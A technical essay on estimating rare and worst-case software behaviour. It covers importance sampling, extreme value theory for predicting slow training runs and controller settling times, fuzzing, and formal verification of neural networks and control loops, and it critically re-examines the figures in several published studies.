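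### Estimating rare failures with importance sampling

If random tests rarely produce a failure, a tester can make dangerous conditions more common and correct the results for this afterwards. This method, called importance sampling, is part of the study of rare events, which Böhme recommends as a source of better software testing methods.

Let u(x) be the probability of input x in use and v(x) its probability in the tests. Each failure counts with the weight u(x)/v(x), and the estimated failure probability is

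(1/n) · Σ u(xᵢ)/v(xᵢ), summed over the tests that fail

In the first region of the snow example, a tester could simulate 1,000 drives and make half of them snowy. About 50 would fail. Snow has a probability of 0.0001 in use and 0.5 in the tests, so each failure has a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which is the true failure rate. Ordinary sampling would take about 5 million drives for an equally precise estimate.

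This works only if the tester knows how common each condition is in use. If snow is ten times as common as the tester thinks, the estimate is ten times too low. The simulated snow must also resemble real snow, and the tests must be independent draws from v. Every input that can fail in use must have some chance of appearing in the tests, or the estimate will silently omit its failures.

A fuzzer can help by finding conditions that cause failures. The tester can then make these conditions more common in a new set of random tests. The tester can't include the fuzzer's own inputs in the estimate, because those inputs depend on earlier results and their probabilities under v are usually unknown.

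Concentrating tests on known dangers leaves fewer for everything else. In the example, all 500 drives without snow pass, so by the rule of three, the failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 0.6%, which is 600 times the overall estimate. One failure among those 500 drives would have a weight of about 2 and raise the overall estimate from 0.001% to about 0.2%.

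## Estimating slower runs than any observed

Ninety training runs in a row that finish within a time limit can show that most runs will, but not how far the others might exceed it. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, is used to estimate this from the slowest runs observed. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-hundred-years flood from a much shorter record. In 2024, Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan applied it to training algorithms and neural-network controllers.

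### Fitting a curve to the slowest runs

The tester chooses a high threshold u and looks only at the runs that take longer. The excess y of such a run is its time minus u. If the threshold is 1,246 milliseconds (ms), a run of 1,670 ms has an excess of 424 ms.

Under fairly broad conditions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the distribution of the ordinary runs looks like. The probability that an excess is greater than y is

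P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape ξ determines how likely very slow runs are:

- If ξ is negative, the tail is bounded. The probability reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, so no run takes longer than u + σ/|ξ|.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). This exponential tail has no upper limit, but every additional 2.3σ makes a run ten times rarer.
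- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and extremely slow runs are much more common. If ξ is 1 or more, even the average excess is infinite.

Real systems can have very different tails. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) reports shapes between −0.12 and −0.08 for a program whose loops have fixed limits. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that the output lengths of language models have a heavy tail, based on 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. On average, the 99th percentile of length for a prompt was about 11 times the median.

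### Return levels

The return level for m runs is the time that one run in m exceeds on average. If q is the share of runs above the threshold, the return level is

z(m) = u + (σ/ξ) · ((m·q)^ξ − 1)

or u + σ · ln(m·q) if ξ is zero.

In one experiment, Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The data were 32,235 census records, and the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After 140 runs, the longest had taken 1,670 ms. They set the threshold at 1,246 ms and estimated a shape of about zero. Their published predictions imply that σ was about 178 ms and that about 13 of the 140 runs exceeded the threshold. For 10,000 runs, this gives

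1,246 + 178 · ln(10,000 × 13/140) ≈ 2,462 ms

which matches their prediction of 2,463 ms to within rounding. The slowest of the 10,000 runs actually took 2,673 ms. The prediction was 8% too low, but much closer than the 1,670 ms observed by then.

A return level isn't an upper limit, so even a perfect estimate of it would often be too low. The probability that at least one of m runs exceeds the return level for m runs is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵐ, or about 63% for large m. To have only a 5% chance that any of 10,000 runs exceeds the limit, the limit must be the return level for about 195,000 runs. In the census example, this is about 2,990 ms, which would have been high enough.

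The shape matters much more. The table shows return levels in milliseconds for three shapes, using the threshold, scale and share of slow runs from the census example.

| Shape | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1,690 | 1,760 | 1,820 |
| 0 | 2,050 | 2,460 | 3,280 |
| 0.3 | 2,960 | 5,260 | 19,000 |

Thirteen slow runs are too few to tell these shapes apart. With n excesses, the standard error of the estimated shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, a formula Zhou (2026) uses in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. For 13 excesses and a shape of zero, it is 0.28, so a 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.5. The formula is only approximate for so few excesses, and a real fit would adjust the scale along with the shape. Still, the census prediction was probably accurate partly by luck.

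### Predictions for support vector machines

Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan repeated this experiment with ten datasets of different sizes, taken from the census records and a bank's marketing records. The baseline was the Bayes-factor test, which accepts the longest time so far as the maximum once 90 consecutive runs have not exceeded it. They fitted the tail to the same 94 to 261 runs that the baseline used. The table gives their results for 10,000 runs, with times in milliseconds.

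| Dataset and number of records | Runs used | Longest so far | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 6,512 | 148 | 401 | 489 | 538 |
| Census, 13,024 | 261 | 555 | 724 | 844 |
| Census, 19,536 | 101 | 1,117 | 1,301 | 1,235 |
| Census, 26,048 | 244 | 1,553 | 2,311 | 2,147 |
| Census, 32,235 | 140 | 1,670 | 2,463 | 2,673 |
| Bank, 9,042 | 134 | 636 | 632 | 654 |
| Bank, 18,084 | 168 | 819 | 1,354 | 1,357 |
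| Bank, 27,126 | 94 | 1,276 | 2,358 | 2,515 |
| Bank, 36,168 | 94 | 1,862 | 3,384 | 3,772 |
| Bank, 44,758 | 193 | 3,515 | 4,935 | 4,378 |

All ten predictions were within 15% of the actual maximum, while the longest time so far was 3% to 51% below it. Extreme value theory was closer than the baseline in 25 of 30 cases across predictions for 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs.

The baseline is easy to beat over such long periods because, if the runs are independent, the slowest of 10,000 has only a 1.4% chance of being among the first 140. For the smallest bank dataset, however, extreme value theory predicted a maximum of 632 ms when one run had already taken 636 ms. A tester can avoid this mistake by never predicting less than the longest time observed.

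Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan report that 22 of the 30 predictions were too low, but their printed figures show 21. They seem to have counted a prediction of 3,931 ms as too low, although the actual maximum was 3,515 ms. Even perfectly estimated return levels would be too low in about 19 of 30 cases, so the count is little evidence of a serious bias. But with so many predictions too low, a return level is a poor choice for a time limit that runs should rarely exceed.

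### Four training algorithms

For larger training algorithms, Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan used DPFuzz to generate random datasets and hyperparameters for up to four hours per algorithm. They started with a threshold two standard deviations above the average time. If this gave an invalid result, such as a return level that fell as the number of runs rose, they lowered the threshold step by step to one standard deviation above the average. They counted a prediction as accurate if its 95% interval contained the actual maximum.

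The table shows the prediction for the longest period tested, with its interval in brackets, and how many of the printed intervals contain the actual maximum. Times are in seconds.

| Algorithm | Runs | Shape | Longest-period prediction | Actual | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16,568 | 0.9 | 20.4 (10.6–30.2) | 26.8 | 1 of 5 |
| Decision tree | 9,348 | 0.16 | 55.8 (54.1–57.4) | 56.9 | 3 of 5 |
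| Discriminant analysis | 3,900 | 0.25 | 3.1 (2.8–3.3) | 3.2 | 1 of 4 |
| Gaussian process | 506 | −0.72 | 43.6 (42.0–45.5) | 44.6 | 1 of 1 |

This gives six hits in 15, or 40%. The published figure is 57%, which is probably eight out of 14. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan count all five decision-tree predictions as accurate, but the actual maximum exceeded the upper end of the interval for 2,000 runs (54.9 seconds against 54.7) and for 5,000 runs (56.9 seconds against 56.4). They also name only three periods for discriminant analysis but print four intervals.

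The interval for logistic regression contained the observed time, but this is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because the interval runs from 10.6 to 30.2 seconds. Its lower end is even below the 10.7-second threshold that defined a slow run. The intervals for shorter periods were narrower, and all of them missed. For 1,000 runs, for example, the prediction was 11.4 seconds with an interval of 10.9 to 11.8, but the slowest run took 26.8 seconds. The shape of 0.9 was also a reason for caution, because it is close to 1, where the average excess becomes infinite.

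Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan conclude that the method becomes more accurate over longer periods. But its intervals also become wider, which makes them more likely to contain the actual result even if the prediction is no better. For logistic regression, the width grew from 0.5 seconds for 500 runs to 19.6 seconds for 10,000.

The Gaussian process was the only algorithm whose fitted tail was bounded. The curve ends at about 45.2 seconds, just above the slowest run of 44.6 seconds, but this limit is an estimate and doesn't prove that no run could be slower. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the curve, also requires a shape parameter above −0.5, as Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues (2017) note in *Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time*, and the estimate here is −0.72.

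### Three neural-network controllers

The other experiments measured how long a controller takes to bring a physical system to rest. A network with 106 neurons tilts a beam to stop a ball at its centre. Another, with 20 neurons, keeps a pendulum upright by moving the cart beneath it. The third has one neuron and controls TORA, a standard test system in which a rotating part has to damp an oscillation.

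Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan ran 10,000 simulations of each system, drawing the starting states and small disturbances at random. A system counted as settled once all its state variables stayed close to zero. Settling times are in simulated seconds, not computing time. Each entry below gives the 95% interval for the slowest run, followed by the actual slowest run in brackets.

| System | 1,000 runs | 2,000 runs | 5,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
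|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and beam | 17.1–17.7 (17.8) | 17.5–18.2 (17.8) | 17.7–18.8 (19.3) | 17.9–19.3 (19.3) |
| Pendulum | 2.9–3.1 (3.0) | 3.0–3.2 (3.0) | 3.1–3.4 (3.3) | 3.1–3.5 (3.4) |
| TORA | 110.8–113.3 (113.5) | 111.5–113.3 (113.5) | 112.1–114.5 (113.5) | 112.5–115.3 (113.5) |

Eight of the 12 intervals (67%) contain the actual maximum: two for the ball and beam, all four for the pendulum, and two for TORA. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan count nine and report 75%. No interval missed by more than half a second.

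The theory fits the controllers better than the training algorithms. Every controller run starts from a state drawn from the same range, and simulated time is free of noise from the computer. The training runs mix different solvers, settings and datasets, so a few unusual combinations can cause most of the slow runs.

The 95% intervals contained the result only 40% or 67% of the time, but some of the misses are to be expected. The intervals cover the uncertainty about the return level, not the variation of the slowest run in a particular series around that level. With an exponential tail, this variation has a standard deviation of 1.28σ even if the tester knows the curve exactly. For the ball and beam, σ was about 0.5 seconds, so the standard deviation would be about 0.6 seconds, while the intervals extended only 0.3 to 0.7 seconds either side of the prediction.

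However, the test was easier than a true forecast. The Gaussian process had only 506 runs, so keeping 500 for checking would have left six to fit the curve. The check for the decision tree used all 9,348 runs, and the longest checks for the controllers used all 10,000. At least some of the runs used to check these predictions must also have helped to produce them. The support vector machine results are better evidence, because those predictions used only the first 261 runs or fewer.

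### Choosing the threshold

No rule gives the right threshold for every program. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary runs in the excesses, so the curve describes the wrong part of the distribution, while one that is too high leaves too few runs for a stable estimate.

One check is to move the threshold slightly and fit the curve again. If the excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the shape should stay about the same. Zhou rejects an estimate if the shape changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves two percentage points up or down, for example from the 95th percentile to the 93rd or 97th. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan lowered their threshold only until they found a valid curve, so they could have accepted a curve that would change a lot with a slightly different threshold.

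Zhou shows that small samples can give misleading shape estimates. The study measured the toxicity of a language model's answers with and without noise added to the model's inputs. With 100 excesses in each group, the noise seemed to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and a statistical test detected no problem with either curve. With 15 times as many prompts, the shapes were almost the same, at 0.907 and 0.916. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two shapes would take about 1,570 excesses in each group.

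Small samples can also make a system look faster than it is. *Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* (2026) fitted a different type of curve to the running times of neural networks. Curves fitted to small samples consistently underestimated how long the slow runs took, and a processor whose speed was set from these estimates missed more than the permitted 5% of deadlines.

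Other studies have used extreme value theory to predict behaviour rather than running time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a language model is to produce an unwanted output after far more queries than it received in testing. It fits a line to the ten highest scores, so a different set of test queries can noticeably change the forecast. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates the worst discrimination by a model and reports that extrapolation was possible in 95% of cases. It counted extrapolation as possible when the fitted tail had a suitable shape, which is a weaker test than comparing the predictions with later results.

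Jiménez Gil and colleagues report that different programs implementing the same fitting method can give different estimates from the same data. They also warn that predictions become more uncertain the further they go beyond the observed times.

### Why fuzzing and extrapolation conflict

Standard extreme value theory requires independent and identically distributed runs. A fuzzer doesn't produce these, because it uses feedback from earlier runs to choose new inputs. That feedback is also why it finds slow inputs much faster than random testing does.

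In the earlier example of sorting ten numbers, suppose the fuzzer has found a list that needs 30 swaps. Exchanging two neighbours changes the count by one, so every new list needs 29 or 31. A curve fitted to these results would suggest a maximum barely above 31, yet the fuzzer soon reaches 45. Shuffling the results before fitting the curve would prevent a statistical test for independence from detecting their order, but it would add no information about lists the fuzzer hasn't tried.

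The theory's assumptions hold for random orderings, but the return level for 10,000 orderings is only about 41 swaps, four fewer than the worst case.

Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan therefore ran DPFuzz in a mode that draws inputs independently, and they controlled input size. This made extrapolation more defensible but gave up the feedback that normally leads DPFuzz to slow runs. Their results describe random datasets and settings, not the slowest ones a guided search could find.

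### Extrapolating from an adaptive fuzzer

Baez and colleagues tried to extrapolate without giving up the feedback. They used DifFuzz, a fuzzer that looks for programs whose running time reveals a secret. It searches for two secrets that make the program execute very different numbers of instructions for the same public input. For example, the running time of a password check that stops at the first wrong character reveals how much of a guess is correct.

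Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs aren't independent and use two partial remedies. They assume that the search becomes fairly stable after a warm-up phase, and they use block bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing blocks of consecutive results instead of single ones, to preserve the dependence between neighbouring results. Neither remedy helps if the fuzzer later finds a new kind of input that changes the distribution. They also limit their claim to the largest difference that the current search is likely to find, which may be smaller than the largest possible.

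The paper's main example is a string comparison from the Java library WSS4J. After 3,226 inputs, the largest difference was 69 instructions, and 13 differences exceeded the threshold of 32. The predicted maximum for the next 20,000 inputs was 73.3, with an interval of 47.7 to 98.9. The actual maximum was 96, so the prediction was 24% too low. But the paper lists a tiny overestimate for this case, apparently because it compares the actual maximum with the upper end of the interval.

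On 14 smaller programs, the average prediction was too low for six, while the Bayes-factor baseline was too low for 11, but the two methods' errors did not differ significantly on most of the programs. On nine larger Java programs, the average prediction was always too high, by 33% to 207%. In one test of the web server Jetty, the largest difference was about 28 when the fuzzer stopped and 54 after it had continued. The prediction of 75 was useful there because it correctly indicated that the search was unfinished. But in four of the nine programs, the fuzzer had already reached its final maximum. For one of these, the prediction was 163, although the largest difference never rose above 53.

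These results suggest that extrapolation can help decide whether to continue a search. However, the method also underestimated the maximum on several of the smaller programs, so there is no general reason to expect it to overestimate when used with an adaptive fuzzer.

Runs can also depend on one another when no fuzzer is involved. Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, repeatedly timed software that locates a self-driving car by comparing laser scans with a map. Each input stayed the same, so only the computer's behaviour could change the time. The correlation between nearby measurements reached 0.74, whereas independent runs would have given about 0.03. If successive runs had a correlation of 0.74 and it faded steadily with distance, 1,000 runs would estimate the average time only about as precisely as 150 independent ones.

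Takano had decided to publish an extrapolation only if the data passed checks of independence and fit. The data failed, so the paper reports only the longest times observed, up to 988 ms for the original program. Some fitted curves looked plausible, which shows why the tester should check independence separately.

### Choosing representative runs

Independent runs can still give a misleading prediction if they don't resemble actual use. In *Upper-bounding Program Execution Time with Extreme Value Theory*, Cazorla, Vardanega and colleagues (2013) point out that the theory offers no way to check whether they do. They give the example of a program that runs ten times a second on an aircraft with a 25-year life. If the aircraft flies 80% of the time, the program runs about 6.3 billion times, under conditions that no test can fully reproduce.

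Some of the most important conditions to test are dangerous to create. Jiménez Gil and colleagues mention a car's steering software during a tyre blowout. If the tests leave out such events, extrapolating further from ordinary driving doesn't make up for their absence.

Cazorla and colleagues recommend identifying everything that affects the running time, such as the input and the initial contents of the processor's memory cache. The tester then sets up conditions at least as slow as those expected in use and samples runs at random under them. If the conditions are at least as slow, the estimate errs toward longer running times.

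A fuzzer can help with the first part of this work, as it can with importance sampling. If DPFuzz finds that one solver is slow when the tolerance is zero, the tester can keep that solver and tolerance fixed and fit the tail to running times from a fresh set of random datasets. The resulting return level applies to datasets of this kind run with those settings.

The estimate still can't account for a slowdown whose cause never occurred in the sample. For example, when SlowFuzz tested bzip2, a curve fitted to the first hour's results would not have revealed the obsolete feature that later slowed decompression about 300-fold.

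## Bounding the worst case by proof

A mathematical proof can provide an upper limit on the worst case, which testing does not provide. The limit holds for every allowed input, including those nobody has tried. Formal verification tools search for such proofs automatically.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

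ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. A test at x = 0.5 gives y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the maximum of y is at least 1.

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This limit is valid but too high, because the method treats the neurons as independent. The first outputs 2 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 1 rather than 0.

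Splitting the range at x = 0, where the second neuron becomes active, gives two linear pieces:

- From −1 to 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x + 1, which is at most 1.
- From 0 to 1, both neurons are active, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1.

The true maximum is therefore exactly 1, and testing had already reached it. Treating each piece as linear matters as much as the split. Interval arithmetic on the right-hand piece still gives an upper bound of 2, and even with pieces 0.1 wide it gives 1.1.

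If the requirement is that y stays below 1.5, interval arithmetic does not prove or disprove it. Interval arithmetic is an incomplete method, which means its proofs are valid but it sometimes gives no answer. A complete method always ends with a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

Better incomplete methods bound each neuron's function with straight lines above and below it. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least αx, so y is at most x + 1 − αx, which never exceeds 2 − α. A slope of 0 gives the old limit of 2, but a slope of 1 gives the true maximum of 1 without splitting. For ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 · ReLU(x), however, the best limit these lines can give is 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5. Splitting at x = 0 lowers the limit to 0.5.

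*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how each split creates two new problems, one for each state of the neuron. With 30 neurons that could be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. Branch-and-bound methods avoid most of them by computing a bound for each case and splitting only the cases that the bound doesn't settle.

No known method avoids exponential growth in verification time on every network. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early complete verifier, shows that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result to networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, some small networks will always be slow to verify, though many others can still be easy.

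### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The track had 24 groups of problems, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

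The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line limits with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It proved 1,982 requirements (59%) and refuted 1,182 (35%). The remaining 209 (6%) include one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The table shows its results for six of the groups.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
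| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the image requirements are that no small change to the pixels of a particular image may change its label. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and advise a pilot which way to turn. When researchers first tried to verify them, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of these problems within 116 seconds each.

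The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, so probably few of its neurons can switch on or off. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify.

The overall shares also depend on the choice of problems. The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of them. Without those, the winner proved 68% and left 9% unsettled. Some groups exclude problems that are easy to prove. In one group built to be difficult, the winner settled only 38 of 60 problems.

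The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, show how much harder it is to prove a requirement than to refute one. SuperSimple runs the gradient attack PGD and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It refuted 1,007 requirements, 85% as many as the winner, but proved only 544, 27% as many. It might have proved more with a graphics processor, which it ran without. Still, an ordinary attack finds most of the counterexamples that the best verifier finds, but most of the proofs need more elaborate methods.

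The runner-up, vibecheck, proved 1,947 requirements and refuted 1,161, with no incorrect answers. Its developers had Anthropic's Claude write the code over two months.

### Reachability analysis of control loops

For a network that controls a vehicle, the proof has to cover a whole run. Reachability analysis starts with the set of all allowed starting states. It computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, then repeats this from the new set. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, no run from those starting states can fail during the time covered.

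Small overestimates can grow from step to step. Suppose a controller moves a cart at position x by −0.5x at each step, which halves its distance from the centre. If x lies between −1 and 1, the movement lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds these ranges as if they were independent and places the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58, although the cart is within 0.001 of the centre. Better tools track how the position and the movement depend on each other, and many also split the starting set into smaller ones.

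Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for four such tools on 12 systems, or 23 problems if each controller and scenario counts separately. Fourteen of the requirements (61%) were proved by at least one tool, seven (30%) were refuted, and two (9%) remained open. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons each, far fewer than the largest networks that verifiers can handle in isolation.

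In one problem, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and a controller with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a safe distance for 5 seconds. All four tools proved that it does, in about 3 seconds or less. Proving that a drone climbs to a set height and stays there was harder. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of each starting position and speed to a hundredth of its original size.

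One of the two open problems is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. The simulated runs look stable, but the computed sets grow too large to prove anything. The other is a cart that balances a pole. CORA proved the cart's requirement only when each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, so the proof covers 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the intended starting states.

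The way a network is trained can make a proof much easier. For a robot that steers around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinarily trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states at a time.

### RampoNN

Reachability analysis can also help a search for failures by ruling out places where none can exist. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) does this for ordinary control code. It uses neural networks to represent both the physical system and the formula for the robustness value, which is the margin by which a run meets its requirement.

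One of their examples is an engine controller whose code has four branches. If it makes ten decisions in a run, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of branches. RampoNN searches them as follows:

1. For each branch, calculate the range of commands it can produce.
2. Take the beginning of a sequence and compute a range that contains the robustness value of every run that starts this way. Widen the range to allow for errors in the two networks.
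3. If the whole range is above zero, discard this beginning and all its continuations. If the whole range is below zero, record it as unsafe.
4. If the range includes zero, extend the beginning by each branch that the system could take next, and go back to step 2.
5. Use the falsification tool S-TaLiRo to look for actual violations in the sequences that remain.

For example, step 3 removes a quarter of the million sequences at once if a first branch has a range of 0.3 to 1.2, but removes none if the range is −0.4 to 0.9.

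The method therefore depends on narrow ranges. Tsujio and colleagues use networks with polynomial activation functions because these allow tighter limits than ReLU. In a water-tank example, the sets computed for these networks had 88–171% more volume than the set reached by 10 million random samples, compared with 324% to about 22,000% more for ReLU networks. With ReLU networks, RampoNN could discard almost nothing and found no violations within three hours, and S-TaLiRo on its own also found none. The full method found the most violations and cut the search time by up to 98%.

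A discarded sequence is guaranteed to be safe only if the assumed limit on the model's error is correct. S-TaLiRo searches the remaining sequences for failures, but it can miss some. After two repairs to the engine code, RampoNN found no further violations in 17 minutes, but it had left a few sequences to S-TaLiRo, so this result does not prove that none remain.

### Limits on training time

Theorems about training algorithms usually give an upper limit on the number of steps. Lloyd's k-means method, for instance, sorts n points into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating until nothing changes. Each round before the last lowers the total squared distance between the points and their centres, so no earlier grouping can return. There are at most kⁿ groupings, so the method always stops. But with 100 points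 and three groups, this limit is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ rounds.

The true worst case is exponential too. In *k-means requires exponentially many iterations even in the plane* (2008), Vattani constructed sets of n points in two dimensions for which the method needs at least 2^(cn) rounds, where c is a positive constant. This holds even when the starting centres are data points, as they often are in practice.

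A year later, Arthur, Manthey and Röglin proved that small random changes to the points make such cases unlikely. If normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to each point in any set in a unit cube, the expected number of rounds is at most a polynomial in n and 1/σ. The polynomial includes the 34th power of n, so it is no use for predicting running times, but it rules out exponential growth on average.

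Suppose a fuzzer mutates datasets by adding fresh noise of this kind to every point, and let P be the limit on the expected number of rounds. The probability that one test takes more than t · P rounds is at most 1/t, so the chance that any of a million tests takes more than 100 million · P rounds is at most 1%. For large enough n, Vattani's datasets take longer than that. The argument holds even if the fuzzer builds on its slowest inputs, because the theorem applies to every starting dataset.

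Insertion sort is different because the orderings next to its worst case are almost as slow, so a fuzzer can climb towards it. Adding random noise to Vattani's construction doesn't produce similarly slow inputs, but an attacker can submit the exact points. For noisy measurements, the theorem gives a good reason not to expect exponential running times, but it doesn't cover data without such noise, such as whole numbers or many identical points.

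For gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights against the gradient, a standard result limits how far the loss f can be from its lowest value f* after T steps:

f(x_T) − f* ≤ L · D² / (2T)

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and L limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights change. The loss must be convex (bowl-shaped) and have a minimum, and each step must use the exact gradient multiplied by 1/L.

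With L = 10 and D = 2, getting within 0.01 of the lowest loss takes at most 10 × 4 / (2 × 0.01) = 2,000 steps. A particular problem may need far fewer. For the loss 5x², starting from x = 2, the gradient is 20, and the first step goes to 2 − 20/10 = 0, which is the minimum. The formula applies to every loss that meets the conditions, so it can be very loose for a particular one. It covers logistic regression if a minimum exists, but not the training of ordinary neural networks, whose loss isn't convex.

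### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies to the property as written, which can differ from what people care about. To write the requirements for the sentence classifiers, researchers paraphrased each sentence, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but it doesn't cover a new paraphrase that lands just outside. A counterexample inside the box may not be a sentence that anyone could write.

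The model of the physical system may also be wrong. For one pendulum, three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and under that model the same controller violates the requirement. Both results are correct under their own timing assumptions, but only one can apply to a given machine.

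Rounding can invalidate a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic. For every x above zero, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) equals 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result for x = 16,777,218 is 2, because the format holds only even numbers at this size and x + 1 rounds up to 16,777,220. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a requirement while another refuted it, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the limits exactly. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

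Verifiers have bugs as well. The organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the problems' creators had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to notice. Ten of ACT's answers on other problems were marked as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

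A theorem about an algorithm also says nothing about mistakes in its code, such as the faulty stopping rule in scikit-learn's newton-cg solver.

A limit on the number of training steps gives a limit in seconds only if the time per step is also limited. If training takes at most 2,000 steps and each takes at most 3 milliseconds, it finishes within 6 seconds. But the 3-millisecond limit is usually measured rather than proven. Proving a limit in seconds would also require modeling the processor, its memory cache and every other program that could delay the run.
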